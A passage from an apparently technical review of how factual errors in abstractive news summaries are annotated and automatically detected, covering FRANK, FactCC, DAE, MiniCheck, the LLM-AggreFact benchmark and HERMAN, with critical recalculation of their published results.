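The annotators were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, who had scored at least 85% on a qualification test. They decided whether each sentence contained an error and, if so, of which type or types. The researchers also included sentences they had deliberately corrupted, and blocked workers who missed too many of them. A sentence counted as wrong if most of its annotators said so, and a summary counted as faulty if it had at least one wrong sentence.

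| System | Faulty summaries | Entity | Circumstance | Coreference | Out-of-article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | | | |
| Simple neural summariser | 74.8% | 46% | 13% | 15% | 14% |
| PtGen | 26.5% | 46% | 0% | 39% | 4% |
| Bottom-Up | 62.6% | 56% | 6% | 17% | 6% |
| BertSum | 27.2% | 37% | 10% | 23% | 13% |
| BART | 23.8% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 17% |
| **XSum** | | | | | |
| PtGen | 96.9% | 28% | 11% | 1% | 34% |
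| TConvS2S | 89.8% | 24% | 18% | 1% | 45% |
| TranS2S | 96.9% | 32% | 15% | 0% | 44% |
| BertS2S | 83.7% | 25% | 23% | 0% | 38% |

The last four columns appear to be shares of the faulty summaries, some of which contain several types of error. The table leaves out the other three error types. The paper's text swaps the rates for BertSum and BART, but the two rates are so close that their order hardly matters.

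The error rates also seem to cover only half the data. Every rate in the table matches a whole number out of 147 CNN/DailyMail articles or 98 XSum articles, and none of the XSum rates is possible with 250 articles. Pooling the smaller counts gives exactly the 60% that the paper reports for all systems together, whereas 250 articles from each dataset would give 65%.

Entity and coreference errors are the most common types on CNN/DailyMail, while out-of-article and entity errors are the most common on XSum. The high share of out-of-article errors on XSum is expected, since the systems learned from summaries full of details missing from the articles. XSum summaries have only one sentence, which leaves little room for coreference errors. PtGen's many coreference errors on CNN/DailyMail probably come from copying. A sentence such as "She was sent off" is correct in the article but misleading if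 the summary leaves out the sentence that says who "she" is.

Entity errors fell sharply as systems improved. On CNN/DailyMail, they affected roughly a third of all the simple summariser's outputs (46% of 74.8%) but only about 6% of BART's. Coreference errors fell much less, from about 11% to 8%. BART's 8% represents at most a dozen summaries, so this only hints that errors between sentences are harder to eliminate.

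Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in 73% to 79% of XSum summaries, depending on the system, while FRANK found errors in 84% to 97% of the same outputs. Part of the difference comes from how errors were counted. The earlier study required all three annotators to mark a common word, while FRANK required only a majority and also counted garbled grammar as an error.

The error types are harder to reconcile. Maynez and colleagues found extrinsic errors in 84% to 91% of the summaries with hallucinations, but FRANK's out-of-article errors appear in only 34% to 45% of the faulty ones. FRANK presents the two categories as equivalent, but its annotators must have labeled many invented names and dates as "entity" or "circumstance" errors. The out-of-article column therefore doesn't measure the full rate of invention.

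### Testing checkers by type

The researchers also used FRANK to test automatic checkers. XSum summaries are worse on average, so if a checker gives them all low scores, its scores will seem to match human judgements even if it can't tell a good XSum summary from a bad one. To remove this effect, the researchers subtracted from each score the average for the same system and dataset, did the same with the human judgements, and correlated what was left.

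No checker correlated strongly with human judgments of factuality. FEQA, the question-answering checker of Durmus and colleagues, had a correlation of 0.00. FactCC, which was trained on artificially corrupted sentences, reached 0.20, only slightly better than ROUGE-1 at 0.14. FactCC's correlation was 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.07 on XSum.

Pagnoni and colleagues then left out one group of errors at a time and measured how each correlation changed, which revealed a weakness in FactCC that a single overall score would not have shown. It was the best checker at catching predicate, entity and circumstance errors, but it was almost useless for coreference and discourse link errors, even though its training examples included swapped pronouns.

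### How far the annotators agreed

Fleiss's kappa was 0.58 for whether a sentence contained an error. On average, 91% of a sentence's annotators agreed with the majority, but the minimum possible with three annotators and two options is 67%, so this is weaker agreement than it appears. It means that about 27% of sentences had a dissenter and two annotators chosen at random agreed on about 82% of sentences.

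Agreement on the type of error was lower, with a kappa of 0.39, even though the researchers measured it only on sentences that all three annotators had marked as wrong. Small differences between the type columns therefore mean little, but the overall error rates are more reliable.

The most reassuring result is a kappa of 0.86 between the crowd's majority verdict and an expert's. It can be much higher than the 0.58 among individual annotators because a majority vote can correct one annotator's mistake. If each annotator is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two annotators agree 82% of the time, but the majority of three is right 97% of the time. However, the comparison involved only one expert and 201 of the 4,942 sentences.

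FRANK may undercount coreference errors, the type that seemed hardest to get rid of, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most annotators make. When two annotators marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all 69.7% of the time. The researchers explain that someone who has just read the article knows who "she" is and may not notice that the summary doesn't identify her.

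More recent annotators have agreed somewhat better. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), two people judged whether articles supported 269 summary sentences and agreed on 87% of them, with a kappa of 0.67. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), annotators could mark a sentence as ambiguous. Five language models then judged the same sentences, and the annotators rechecked any sentence on which a model disagreed with them.

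### Do people forgive one bad sentence?

FRANK's annotators judged one sentence at a time. Many other datasets have only one verdict per summary, which should be "unfaithful" if any sentence is wrong. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people instead accept a summary if most of it is right.

They tested this in three steps:

1. Five LLM judges, which are language models prompted to decide whether text is faithful, gave each sentence of a summary a 1 for faithful or a 0 for unfaithful.
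2. The researchers combined these into a minimum, which is 0 if any sentence fails, and a mean. A three-sentence summary with one error has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67.
3. They measured how well each of the two scores correlated with the dataset's own labels.

If people apply the strict rule and the judges make few enough mistakes, the minimum should correlate better than the mean. The researchers prove this under simplifying assumptions, such as every sentence having the same chance of being faithful. If the mean does at least as well, that is evidence that people are more lenient. The mean correlated better for all five judges on two of the four datasets, and for three of the five on the other two.

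The evidence about human annotators is weaker than that count suggests. The clearest result came from HaluEval, a set of 20,000 summaries, where the mean won by 0.05 to 0.12. But HaluEval labelled the published CNN/DailyMail highlights as faithful and had ChatGPT write the unfaithful summaries, so nobody read and judged the summaries to produce the labels. The result therefore can't show how people judge a summary, though it may show that some highlights contain unsupported sentences. The other dataset on which the mean always won consists largely of answers to questions, and the reviewer could understand only 28 of the 61 sentences sampled from it.

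The test is inconclusive for news. The most relevant dataset is AggreFact-CNN, which has human-derived labels for 1,017 CNN/DailyMail summaries. The two scores differed by at most about 0.02 on this dataset, well within the margin of error. The judges' measured error rates of 12% to 16% were below the proof's 17.5% limit, but the samples were small enough that the true rates could exceed it. In the researchers' simulation, the gap could be as small as 0.03 even if annotators had been lenient on 60% of the summaries.

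A manual review gives more direct evidence of mistakes in the labels. All five judges objected to something in 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN. A reviewer checked the 13 sentences that all five had rejected and confirmed errors in 10. One said that Barcelona were six points clear, when the article said their manager was six games away from winning the title. Another was a leftover web link to Manchester United news.

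The true share of mislabelled summaries could be higher, since an error had to be obvious enough for all five judges to object. These labels also distort the scores of checkers, because a checker that catches the Barcelona error is marked wrong.

People may still miss errors when they judge single sentences. Zhang, Feng and Zhou split sentences from two other datasets into smaller claims. They reviewed 20 sentences that people had passed but that contained a claim all five judges had rejected, and found errors in nine. In one, sales-tax collection had increased by 40%, but according to the source it had risen to 40% from 32% a year earlier.

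### Four types and ten types

Most later work on news has used a simpler scheme. Tang, Goyal and colleagues wanted to combine four datasets whose annotators had sorted errors into different types in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022). They kept the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors and added a second, between errors in noun phrases (roughly, the people and things in a sentence) and errors in predicates.

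*Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization* (Chan, Zeng and Ji, 2023) illustrates the four combinations with an article about a house fire. A boy named David saw the flames while on a FaceTime call to his father and woke his mother, Marcy Smith. If a summary has him calling "Maggie Smith", who isn't in the article, that is an extrinsic noun phrase error. If it has him calling Marcy, the error is intrinsic. Saying that David was eating is an extrinsic predicate error, while saying that he was "engulfed" is an intrinsic one, because the article uses that word about the house.

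This scheme restores the distinction between misuse and invention, which FRANK blurs. But Tang and colleagues dropped coreference and discourse link errors because most of their datasets lacked them, and the scheme still has no separate type for number errors. Their example of an extrinsic noun phrase error is a magnitude-7.5 earthquake, so a wrong measurement falls in the same class as an invented person.

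FRANK's labels also convert poorly to other error schemes. Tang and colleagues relabeled every FRANK entity error as an extrinsic noun phrase error. By that rule, the swapped teams in summary (a) would count as invented, although both names are in the match report. They acknowledge that the conversion was less accurate for FRANK than for the other datasets. The labels in those datasets also conflict with FRANK's on whether some summaries contain an error.

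The four types are hard for programs to tell apart. Chan and colleagues trained a checker to predict them by comparing who did what in the summary and in the article. Its balanced accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 63.6% for an ordinary BERT model. On XSum it was much worse at recognising intrinsic errors than extrinsic ones. The researchers suspect it had learned the shortcut of treating heavy rewording as a sign of invention.

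*From Tokens to Semantics* (September 2026), by Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY, does separate errors in names from errors in numbers. It lists ten kinds of error in summaries of financial texts: entity swaps, numerical errors, flipped negations, temporal confusion, invented causes, unsupported inferences, fabricated details, merged claims, omitted qualifiers and over-generalisation.

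| Summary | FRANK | Four types | Ten types |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) teams exchanged | entity | intrinsic noun phrase | entity swap |
| (b) 3-2 instead of 3-1 | circumstance, entity or out-of-article | extrinsic noun phrase | numerical error |
| (c) goals credited to Lind | entity | intrinsic noun phrase | entity swap |
| (d) invented semi-final | circumstance or out-of-article | extrinsic noun phrase | fabricated detail |
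| (e) true remark about the champions | out-of-article | extrinsic noun phrase | fabricated detail |

The ten types let researchers count swapped names and wrong numbers directly. They also single out easily missed distortions such as turning "may acquire" into "will acquire", which FRANK would treat as a circumstance error, along with wrong dates and places. But the ten types don't include misleading pronouns, and like the other two schemes, they can't separate the true remark in (e) from the invention in (d). FaithBench, a 2025 benchmark, comes closer by classifying unsupported additions as benign or unwanted.

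The ten types also overlap. A wrong date fits both "numerical error", whose definition includes dates, and "temporal confusion", which covers the wrong dating of events. The labels are also less well supported than FRANK's. Pawar and colleagues had a language model write fictional financial texts designed to provoke each kind of error, for instance by placing similar company names or figures such as 3.2% and 3.7% close together. Another language model, GPT-4.1, then judged the summaries. The labels therefore reflect one model's judgments on artificial texts and don't measure how often each error occurs in the news.

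## FactCC: a checker trained on swapped names and numbers

FactCC is an automatic checker trained on about a million sentences, half of which a program had deliberately made wrong. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built it this way at the software company Salesforce because no large collection of hand-labelled summaries existed. They tried to gather one through crowdsourcing, but the annotators agreed too little for the labels to be reliable. When a program changes a name in a true sentence, the new sentence is already known to be wrong, so no one has to label it by hand. But summarisers often make kinds of errors that the program doesn't imitate.

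### Making the errors

The method needs only articles, without summaries. Kryściński and colleagues took theirs from CNN/DailyMail. They chose the changes after studying the output of real summarisers, in which most errors involved names, numbers or pronouns. The program handles each article in four steps:

1. It picks a sentence at random and stores it with the label "consistent".
2. It translates the sentence into another language, such as French or Chinese, and back into English. The result should have the same meaning in different words, so it also gets the label "consistent".
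3. It makes wrong versions of these sentences, with the label "inconsistent". One change replaces a name with another name from the article, and another does the same with a number or date. A third exchanges pronouns of the same grammatical kind, such as "his" and "your". The last adds "not" to a verb like "was", or removes it.
4. It deletes or repeats a few words at random in all the examples, so that the checker learns to tolerate clumsy output.

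The fictional match report from earlier gives these results:

| Change | Sentence in the report | New sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Ana Ruiz scored twice. | Ana Ruiz scored two goals. | consistent |
| Name swap | Ana Ruiz scored twice. | Marta Lind scored twice. | inconsistent |
| Number swap | Northfield beat Easton 3-1 before 12,400 people. | Northfield beat Easton 3-1 before 3-1 people. | inconsistent |
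| Negation | Easton's Marta Lind was sent off. | Easton's Marta Lind wasn't sent off. | inconsistent |
| Noise | Easton's Marta Lind was sent off. | Easton's Marta Lind was was sent off. | consistent |

The pronoun swap has nothing to work on, because the report contains no pronouns.

The name swap reproduces the mistake in summary (c), which credits Ruiz's goals to Lind. The program could not produce the other four faulty summaries. Reversing the teams, as in (a), takes two replacements, but a swap makes only one, so the result would be "Easton beat Easton". Every replacement comes from the report, which does not contain the score 3-2 in (b), the cup semi-final in (d) or the league title in (e). FactCC's training data therefore contains hardly any invented material.

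Some of the swaps are also too easy to detect. A reader can tell that "3-1 people" is wrong without seeing the article. In one of the paper's examples, the football coach Guy Luzon becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux", because the program keeps people, places and institutions in a single group. A network can learn to recognise such sentences as odd without comparing them with the article.

### The classifier and its highlights

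FactCC is a BERT network with one extra layer that chooses between the two labels. Its input is the whole article and one summary sentence, since that sentence may combine facts from several parts of the article. Kryściński and colleagues trained it on 1,003,355 examples.

A second version, FactCCX, also marks the passage in the article that ought to support the sentence and the words in the sentence that are wrong. The program also generates these labels automatically, because it records where it found each sentence and which words it changed. One article quotes Angela Moore, a publicist, on the singer B.B. King, who was back home after a hospital stay. The summary described Moore herself as "back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren", and FactCCX correctly rejected the sentence.

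The highlights seem to help people. In a trial with 100 sentences, crowd workers who saw them took 178 seconds per sentence instead of 225, and agreement between workers, measured by kappa, rose from 0.16 to 0.25. Kryściński and colleagues describe this rise as a 38% increase, but it is 61% if measured from the starting value. Agreement was poor with or without the highlights. It might have risen because the highlights steered workers towards the same answer, whether right or wrong. The trial compared only speed and agreement, not accuracy.

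### What an F1 of 0.51 means

For the main test, the researchers themselves labelled 503 sentences from the output of ten summarisers trained on CNN/DailyMail. They compared FactCC with BERT networks trained on existing entailment and fact-checking datasets.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on entailment | 51.51% | 0.09 |
| BERT trained on fact-checking | 52.07% | 0.09 |
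| FactCC | 74.15% | 0.51 |
| FactCCX | 72.88% | 0.50 |

F1 combines precision and recall, as it does in ROUGE. Here precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong sentences that the checker flags. A checker can have an F1 of only 0.51 and an accuracy of 74% when few sentences are wrong.

Only 14% of the examples in FactCC's validation set contained errors, according to *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021). If the test set had the same share, about 70 of its 503 sentences were wrong and 433 were right. Apart from rounding, the two published scores then imply that FactCC flagged about 43 of the wrong sentences and 55 of the right ones, for a recall of 61% (43/70) and a precision of 44% (43/98).

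More than half of the sentences FactCC flagged were therefore correct, even though it passed 87% of the correct sentences. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect sentences, its F1 would be about 0.70 and its balanced accuracy would be unchanged. An editor who has to read every flagged sentence would care more about precision than balanced accuracy.

The same calculation shows that the entailment network caught only about 5% of the errors and passed almost everything. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the researchers had removed the neutral examples, those neither entailed nor contradicted, from the network's training data. It was therefore never trained on unsupported additions.

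FactCC also led at first on a second test, which has 373 article sentences, each paired with a correct and an incorrect summary sentence. A checker should score the correct one higher. FactCC chose wrongly 30.0% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the best entailment model then available and 35.9% for one based on BERT. But Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, trained a BERT entailment model that was wrong 27.7% of the time. Using a newer network, ELECTRA, reduced this to 18.0%, close to the 16.1% error rate for people. On this test, at least, training on artificial errors gave FactCC no lasting advantage over training on ordinary entailment data.

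### Errors that swaps do not imitate

Goyal and Durrett argued in a 2021 paper that artificial errors differ too much from real ones. They examined 100 summaries that BART had written for XSum articles and found that 60% of the errors were extrinsic. The swaps add no new facts to a sentence, so they give a checker few examples of such errors.

Most of the errors on CNN/DailyMail were intrinsic, which should suit FactCC better, but many came from compressing or joining sentences. One summary said that two Delaware boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The artificial data included mix-ups about who did what, but almost all of them came from pronoun swaps.

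Goyal and Durrett then tested whether the mismatch mattered. They made one set of XSum training data with FactCC's method and another from the worst output of a paraphrasing program. Checkers trained on either set were right at least 94% of the time on new artificial errors of the same kind. On 500 XSum summaries annotated by people, their balanced accuracy was between 50.9% and 54.2%, close to guessing. Results were better on FactCC's own CNN/DailyMail test, at up to 76.7%. The objection is therefore strongest for XSum, where FactCC's scores had also barely correlated with human judgements in the FRANK study.

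Planted errors are unreliable for testing checkers too. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) inserted one, two or three errors into XSum reference summaries. The average score from FEQA, the question-answering checker, fell steadily from 27.9 for the original summaries to 15.8 for those with three wrong names. But on 250 summaries written by a neural network, FEQA's scores showed no useful relation to the number of errors. ROUGE-1 failed both tests. A checker that misses planted errors is probably bad, but one that catches them may still miss real ones.

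### Judging one link at a time

Goyal and Durrett's own checker, DAE (for dependency arc entailment), judges the grammatical links within a sentence instead of the sentence as a whole. A dependency parser, a standard tool, first breaks the sentence into arcs, each of which joins a word to another word that depends on it. "Marta Lind scored twice" has three:

- scored → Lind (who scored)
- Lind → Marta (part of the name)
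- scored → twice (how often)

For each arc, the checker decides whether the article supports the relation between the two words. The match report supports the second and third arcs but not the first, so DAE can show that the mistake is in who scored.

A network processes the article and summary together and produces a list of numbers representing each word in its context. The checker joins the lists for the two words of an arc, and a final layer turns them into the probability that the article supports the arc.

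The 2020 version averaged these probabilities over the sentence. If the three arcs above get 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, the average is 0.65, which looks acceptable even though the sentence names the wrong scorer. Under the paper's definition, a single unsupported arc makes a summary unfaithful, but using the lowest score instead of the average gave unstable results. The 2021 version applies the one-arc rule.

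To get labelled arcs for the 2020 version, Goyal and Durrett had a network write ten paraphrases of each sentence. They assumed that new arcs in the lowest-ranked paraphrases were wrong, unless they also appeared in a trusted paraphrase or the top-ranked one. Their own labels for 100 sentence pairs agreed with the automatic ones 82% of the time.

A copy of DAE trained only on random word swaps was right on 98.5% of arcs in new swapped sentences, but on only 29.6% in sentences where a synonym had replaced a word and every arc was still correct. It had learned to treat a changed word as an error. FactCC's back-translated paraphrases guard against this, so the result applies less to FactCC than to checkers trained on swaps without paraphrases.

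For the 2021 version, the researchers used 2,000 of the XSum summaries in which Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked the unsupported words. They counted an arc as wrong if either of its words was marked. The table gives balanced accuracy on the 500 held-out XSum summaries.

| Training data | Checker that judges the whole summary | DAE |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps and other rule-made changes | 50.9% | 51.2% |
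| Poor machine paraphrases | 54.2% | 53.0% |
| 2,000 human-annotated summaries | 65.6% | 78.7% |

The artificial sets had at least 40,000 examples each, so real errors mattered far more than the number of examples. Detailed labels also helped. When the researchers gave DAE only one verdict per summary, so that it had to infer which arcs were wrong, it scored 70.9%. By that measure, about eight points of its 13-point lead over the whole-summary checker came from the marked words and five from judging arcs.

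Each kind of training data, human annotations or swaps, worked on the dataset whose errors it resembled. On CNN/DailyMail, the best checker trained on human annotations from XSum scored only 55.9%, well below the 76.7% achieved by training on swaps.

DAE did work on four summarisers it had not trained on, scoring between 74% and 85% on each. But each of the 500 articles in this collection has five summaries, and the 2,000 training summaries from the other sources covered every article, so the test does not show how DAE performs on unfamiliar articles.

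DAE's arcs don't mark negation or quantity, so the network has to infer them from the surrounding words. DAE can also miss an error when dropping a word changes a sentence's meaning without creating a wrong arc.

### Ignoring unsupported words in training

Because DAE locates errors, it can also help to clean up the references that teach summarisers to invent. Goyal and Durrett ran it on XSum's training summaries and changed the training objective to

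Σ Mᵢ × log p(word i | article, earlier words)

where Mᵢ is 1 for a supported word and 0 for an unsupported one. If a reference for the match report ended "in the cup semi-final", the network would get no reward for predicting "cup" or "semi-final". It would still see those words when it predicted the next one, so the sentence would stay intact as context.

The method also discards some supported words. It treats a word as unsupported if any of its arcs is unsupported, so an unsupported link between "beat" and "semi-final" removes "beat" too. The version of DAE that Goyal and Durrett used found 84% of the unsupported words, but only 62% of the words it marked were unsupported. They chose that version for its results on the test data, so both figures are optimistic.

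They trained three BART summarisers on 50,000 examples each and had seven people judge each one's summaries of 50 articles.

| Training | Summaries with an error, according to DAE | Average share of human votes for "factual" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 37.4% |
| Loss truncation | 70.9% | 39.1% |
| Ignoring unsupported words | 61.4% | 46.5% |

DAE's scores are weak evidence because the same checker had selected the training words. The human votes are independent of it and show a gain of nine points, but they cover only 50 articles, and most still judged the summaries inaccurate. All three summarisers also started from a network already trained on the full XSum references, so the method had to undo learned tendencies to make errors as well as prevent new ones.

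### MiniCheck's harder artificial examples

Durrett later returned to artificial data but built it differently. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) uses a language model to write examples in which a claim depends on several facts, each spread over more than one sentence. A checker can't judge these claims by looking for a word that seems out of place.

One method starts from a claim that a person wrote:

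1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into its separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. "Lind's team lost" might become "Marta Lind plays for Easton" and "Easton lost to Northfield".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version without one of the sentences. If the remaining material no longer establishes the fact, this version doesn't support the claim.
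5. The program combines the facts into shorter claims and pairs them with both documents. The second document still supports any claim that leaves out the missing fact.

The same claim therefore appears with both labels, and the only way to tell the cases apart is to read the document. In FactCC's data, by contrast, the article stays the same and the claim changes.

The second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document in one sentence and splits each summary into facts. The program then deletes the document's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts the remaining text still supports. It also checks each summary against the other two thirds, which may repeat some of its information in other words.

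The two methods produced 14,000 examples, to which the researchers added 21,000 from a difficult entailment dataset. They trained Flan-T5, a network with 770 million parameters, on the combined set. Without the artificial examples, its average score on their benchmark fell from 74.7% to 59.9%. When three of the researchers rechecked 80 examples, they found that the automatic label was right for only about 79%.

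They also tried a method closer to FactCC's, in which GPT-4 summarised news articles and then planted errors in the summaries. A checker trained on these did worse than guessing on claims that needed several facts to verify. This supports Goyal and Durrett's objection to simple planted errors, but it also shows that the problem was how people made artificial data, not the use of artificial data itself.

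The benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, originally combined ten datasets of claims that people had checked against documents. Two contain news summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and the others cover dialogue, answers to questions and Wikipedia. A checker's score is its average balanced accuracy across the datasets. MiniCheck scored 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%, while DAE scored 64.9%. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

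Splitting claims into separate facts before checking them made little difference on average. It changed GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, it raised GPT-4's score from 66.7% to 70.1%, perhaps because those summaries have several sentences, but lowered MiniCheck's from 69.9% to 65.9%.

### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

LLM-AggreFact has since gained an eleventh dataset and a public ranking, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. A larger MiniCheck, with seven billion parameters, was at one point in first place with a score of 77.4%. Two later papers give reasons for caution about small differences at this level.

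Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, sampled 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including all 11 in the benchmark. They found 6.7% mislabeled and 9.1% ambiguous, for instance because the answer depended on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. After they corrected or removed these claims, the larger MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth of nine checkers.

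The CNN/DailyMail labels were especially unreliable. The sample had 47 supported and 47 unsupported summaries from that dataset before correction, and 62 supported, 21 unsupported and 12 ambiguous afterwards. Zhang, Feng and Zhou found the opposite mistake in the same dataset, where some summaries labelled faithful contained errors. Seo and colleagues looked only at claims on which at least one of four language models disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any wrong label that all four models agreed with. Their corrections may also favour checkers that resemble those models.

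In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short explanation before its verdict. It scored 78.1%, but unlike MiniCheck, it was trained on the benchmark's development examples, which come from the same datasets as the test. A version that gave only the verdict scored 57.5%, which they take as proof that the reasoning is essential. That version also scored 21.7% on a set of scientific claims, where guessing would give 50%. A result that low suggests a fault in its training or output, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning.

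By November 2026, the top systems were too close to rank. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) combined three commercial models and scored 79.51% on the 29,320 test claims. The best published average was 79.45%, and the five leading systems were within a point of one another. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells the checker, put their margin of error at about one point either way. The test labels are also public, so any of the newer models may have been trained on them.

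| Checker | Average | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | 75.3% | 66.7% | 76.5% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters (2024) | 74.7% | 69.9% | 74.3% |
| nimble-v4-max, 27 billion parameters (2026) | 79.5% | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| GauntletScore (2026) | 79.5% | 76.5% | 75.0% |

The 2024 averages cover ten datasets, and the 2026 averages cover eleven. The rise in the average is misleading for news summaries, because on CNN/DailyMail the small MiniCheck from 2024 scores higher than all six systems with the best published averages in 2026.

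GauntletScore does better there, partly because it checks a summary one sentence at a time. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models alone caught 21. The test has so few unsupported summaries that each one changes the score by almost a point, and the margin of error runs from 69.8% to 83.0%. If the labels are as doubtful as Seo and colleagues found, the real uncertainty is larger.

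Numbers remain a weak point even for this system. A separate rule compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. Across the whole benchmark, the rule correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

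## HERMAN: checking dates, amounts and counts

Wrong numbers are easy to overlook. In a match report, a crowd of 12,900 looks as plausible as the true figure of 12,400. A wrong figure may also be one that the article gives for something else. In *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020) built a checker for such errors called HERMAN, after a fact-checker in an American sitcom. They used it to choose among several candidate summaries of the same article.

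In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a BBC article says rescuers are still looking for victims of a new eruption of Mount Sinabung in Indonesia, and adds that the volcano killed more than a dozen people in 2014. The summary says the new eruption killed at least 11 people and injured at least 20 others. Zhao and colleagues trace the death toll to the 2014 eruption. "At least 11" would be compatible with "more than a dozen" if both described the same event, so a checker has to establish what a number counts as well as how large it is.

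In another example, one victim of a telephone fraud lost 5,000, but in the summary hundreds of customers lost more than 100,000. Numbers are easier to check in one way, because writers rarely refer back to them with pronouns that the checker would have to resolve.

### Training on swapped quantities

HERMAN covers seven types of quantity: dates, times, percentages, sums of money, measurements, ordinals such as "third", and cardinal numbers such as "three". In XSum, 55% of summaries contain at least one. Dates appear in 29%, cardinals in 25%, and percentages and measurements in 1% each.

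Like FactCC, HERMAN learns from errors that a program has planted, but the program plants them in reference summaries:

1. It takes a reference that contains a quantity and labels it "verified".
2. It makes a copy in which a random quantity of the same type from the article replaces the original, and labels the copy "unverified".
3. It labels each token in both versions, to show which quantities it has changed.
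4. If the article offers no suitable replacement, it discards both versions.

One article reports that a tax on insurance premiums will rise from 6% to 9.5%. Suppose the reference summary is "Insurance tax will rise to 9.5%". The swapped copy might read "Insurance tax will rise to 6%", which is a realistic mistake. In the reference, "9.5" gets the label B-V, for the beginning of a verified quantity, and "%" gets I-V, for its continuation. In the copy, "6" gets B-U and "%" gets I-U, where U means unverified. All other words get O.

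The network reads the first 400 tokens of the article, the summary, and marks that show where the summary's quantities are. It predicts a label for every token and a probability that the whole summary is verified. Training lowers a combined loss:

loss = 0.66 × token loss + 0.34 × summary loss

Both parts of the loss use −log p, as in training a summariser. The weights make the token labels count about twice as much as the overall verdict.

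HERMAN trained on 190,370 examples, half of each kind. On new pairs made in the same way, its overall label for each pair was correct 80.12% of the time. It identified the first token of 71% of the swapped quantities. Starting from BERT's word vectors raised the overall accuracy only to 80.23% and tripled the training time.

### What the 80% measures

The "verified" label depends on the article supporting the numbers in the reference, which it often doesn't in XSum. Zhao and colleagues report that fewer than 16% of the test references have quantities that also appear in the article. If 55% of the references contain a quantity, that is fewer than three in ten of the references with quantities.

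The article may support some of the other numbers in different words. For example, one reference summary mentions a "three-car" crash, and the article says the occupants of all three vehicles suffered injuries. But HERMAN must also have learned to accept many numbers that no reader could confirm from the article. FactCC avoided this problem because the correct sentences in its training data came from the articles.

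The swaps make matters worse because every replacement number comes from the article, while most of the reference numbers do not. A checker could therefore do well with the absurd rule of rejecting any summary whose number appears in the article and accepting the rest.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of this rule's accuracy. The test has 10,592 examples, so it should contain 5,296 references and as many swapped copies. The rule would correctly reject all the copies, but it would also reject the references whose numbers appear in the article. There are at most about 1,813 of these (16% of XSum's 11,334 test summaries), so the rule would correctly accept at least about 3,483 references. Its accuracy would be at least (5,296 + 3,483) / 10,592, or about 83%. This is higher than HERMAN's accuracy on the test, even though the rule would accept every invented number.

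An accuracy of 80% on the swapped pairs doesn't prove that HERMAN learned to compare numbers with the article in a sensible way. Zhao and colleagues print four pairs of summaries from their later human test. In two of them, HERMAN preferred the number that the article contains, but in a third it chose a summary about a "six-year-old girl" when the article says she was three.

### Choosing among the candidates

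HERMAN scores each candidate summary from a beam search, and the program returns the one with the highest score. Maynez and colleagues had similarly used entailment to choose among the outputs of different systems. Zhao and colleagues tried two scores. One is the probability that the whole summary is verified. The other averages the probabilities of the token labels, counting the unverified ones as negative.

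The table shows the ROUGE-1 results for BART on XSum.

| Candidate chosen | Precision | Recall | F1 | Quantities per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART's first choice | 41.54 | 49.64 | 44.57 | 0.89 |
| Highest HERMAN summary score | 43.52 | 47.88 | 44.79 | 0.92 |
| Highest HERMAN token score | 42.78 | 48.51 | 44.73 | 0.88 |
| Most quantities shared with the article | 41.66 | 49.46 | 44.55 | 0.95 |
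| Shortest | 46.95 | 45.50 | 45.40 | 0.69 |

Choosing the shortest candidate without looking at the article gives a higher F1 than HERMAN, although the paper's text reports the best F1 for HERMAN. It also gives higher ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores. HERMAN beat the shortest candidate with the two older summarisers, BertSum and TConvS2S, but improved on their first choices by only 0.20 and 0.05 points.

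Shorter summaries would also produce higher precision and lower recall, so the BART result is weak evidence about whether the numbers improved. ROUGE is a particularly poor measure here because it also rewards numbers that appear only in the reference.

HERMAN also replaced many summaries that had no quantity to correct. It kept BART's first choice for only 17% of the articles and replaced about 9,380 summaries. Only 6,612 of BART's first choices contained a quantity, so at least 2,700 of the replaced ones had none. HERMAN may have replaced these because every example it was trained on contained a quantity.

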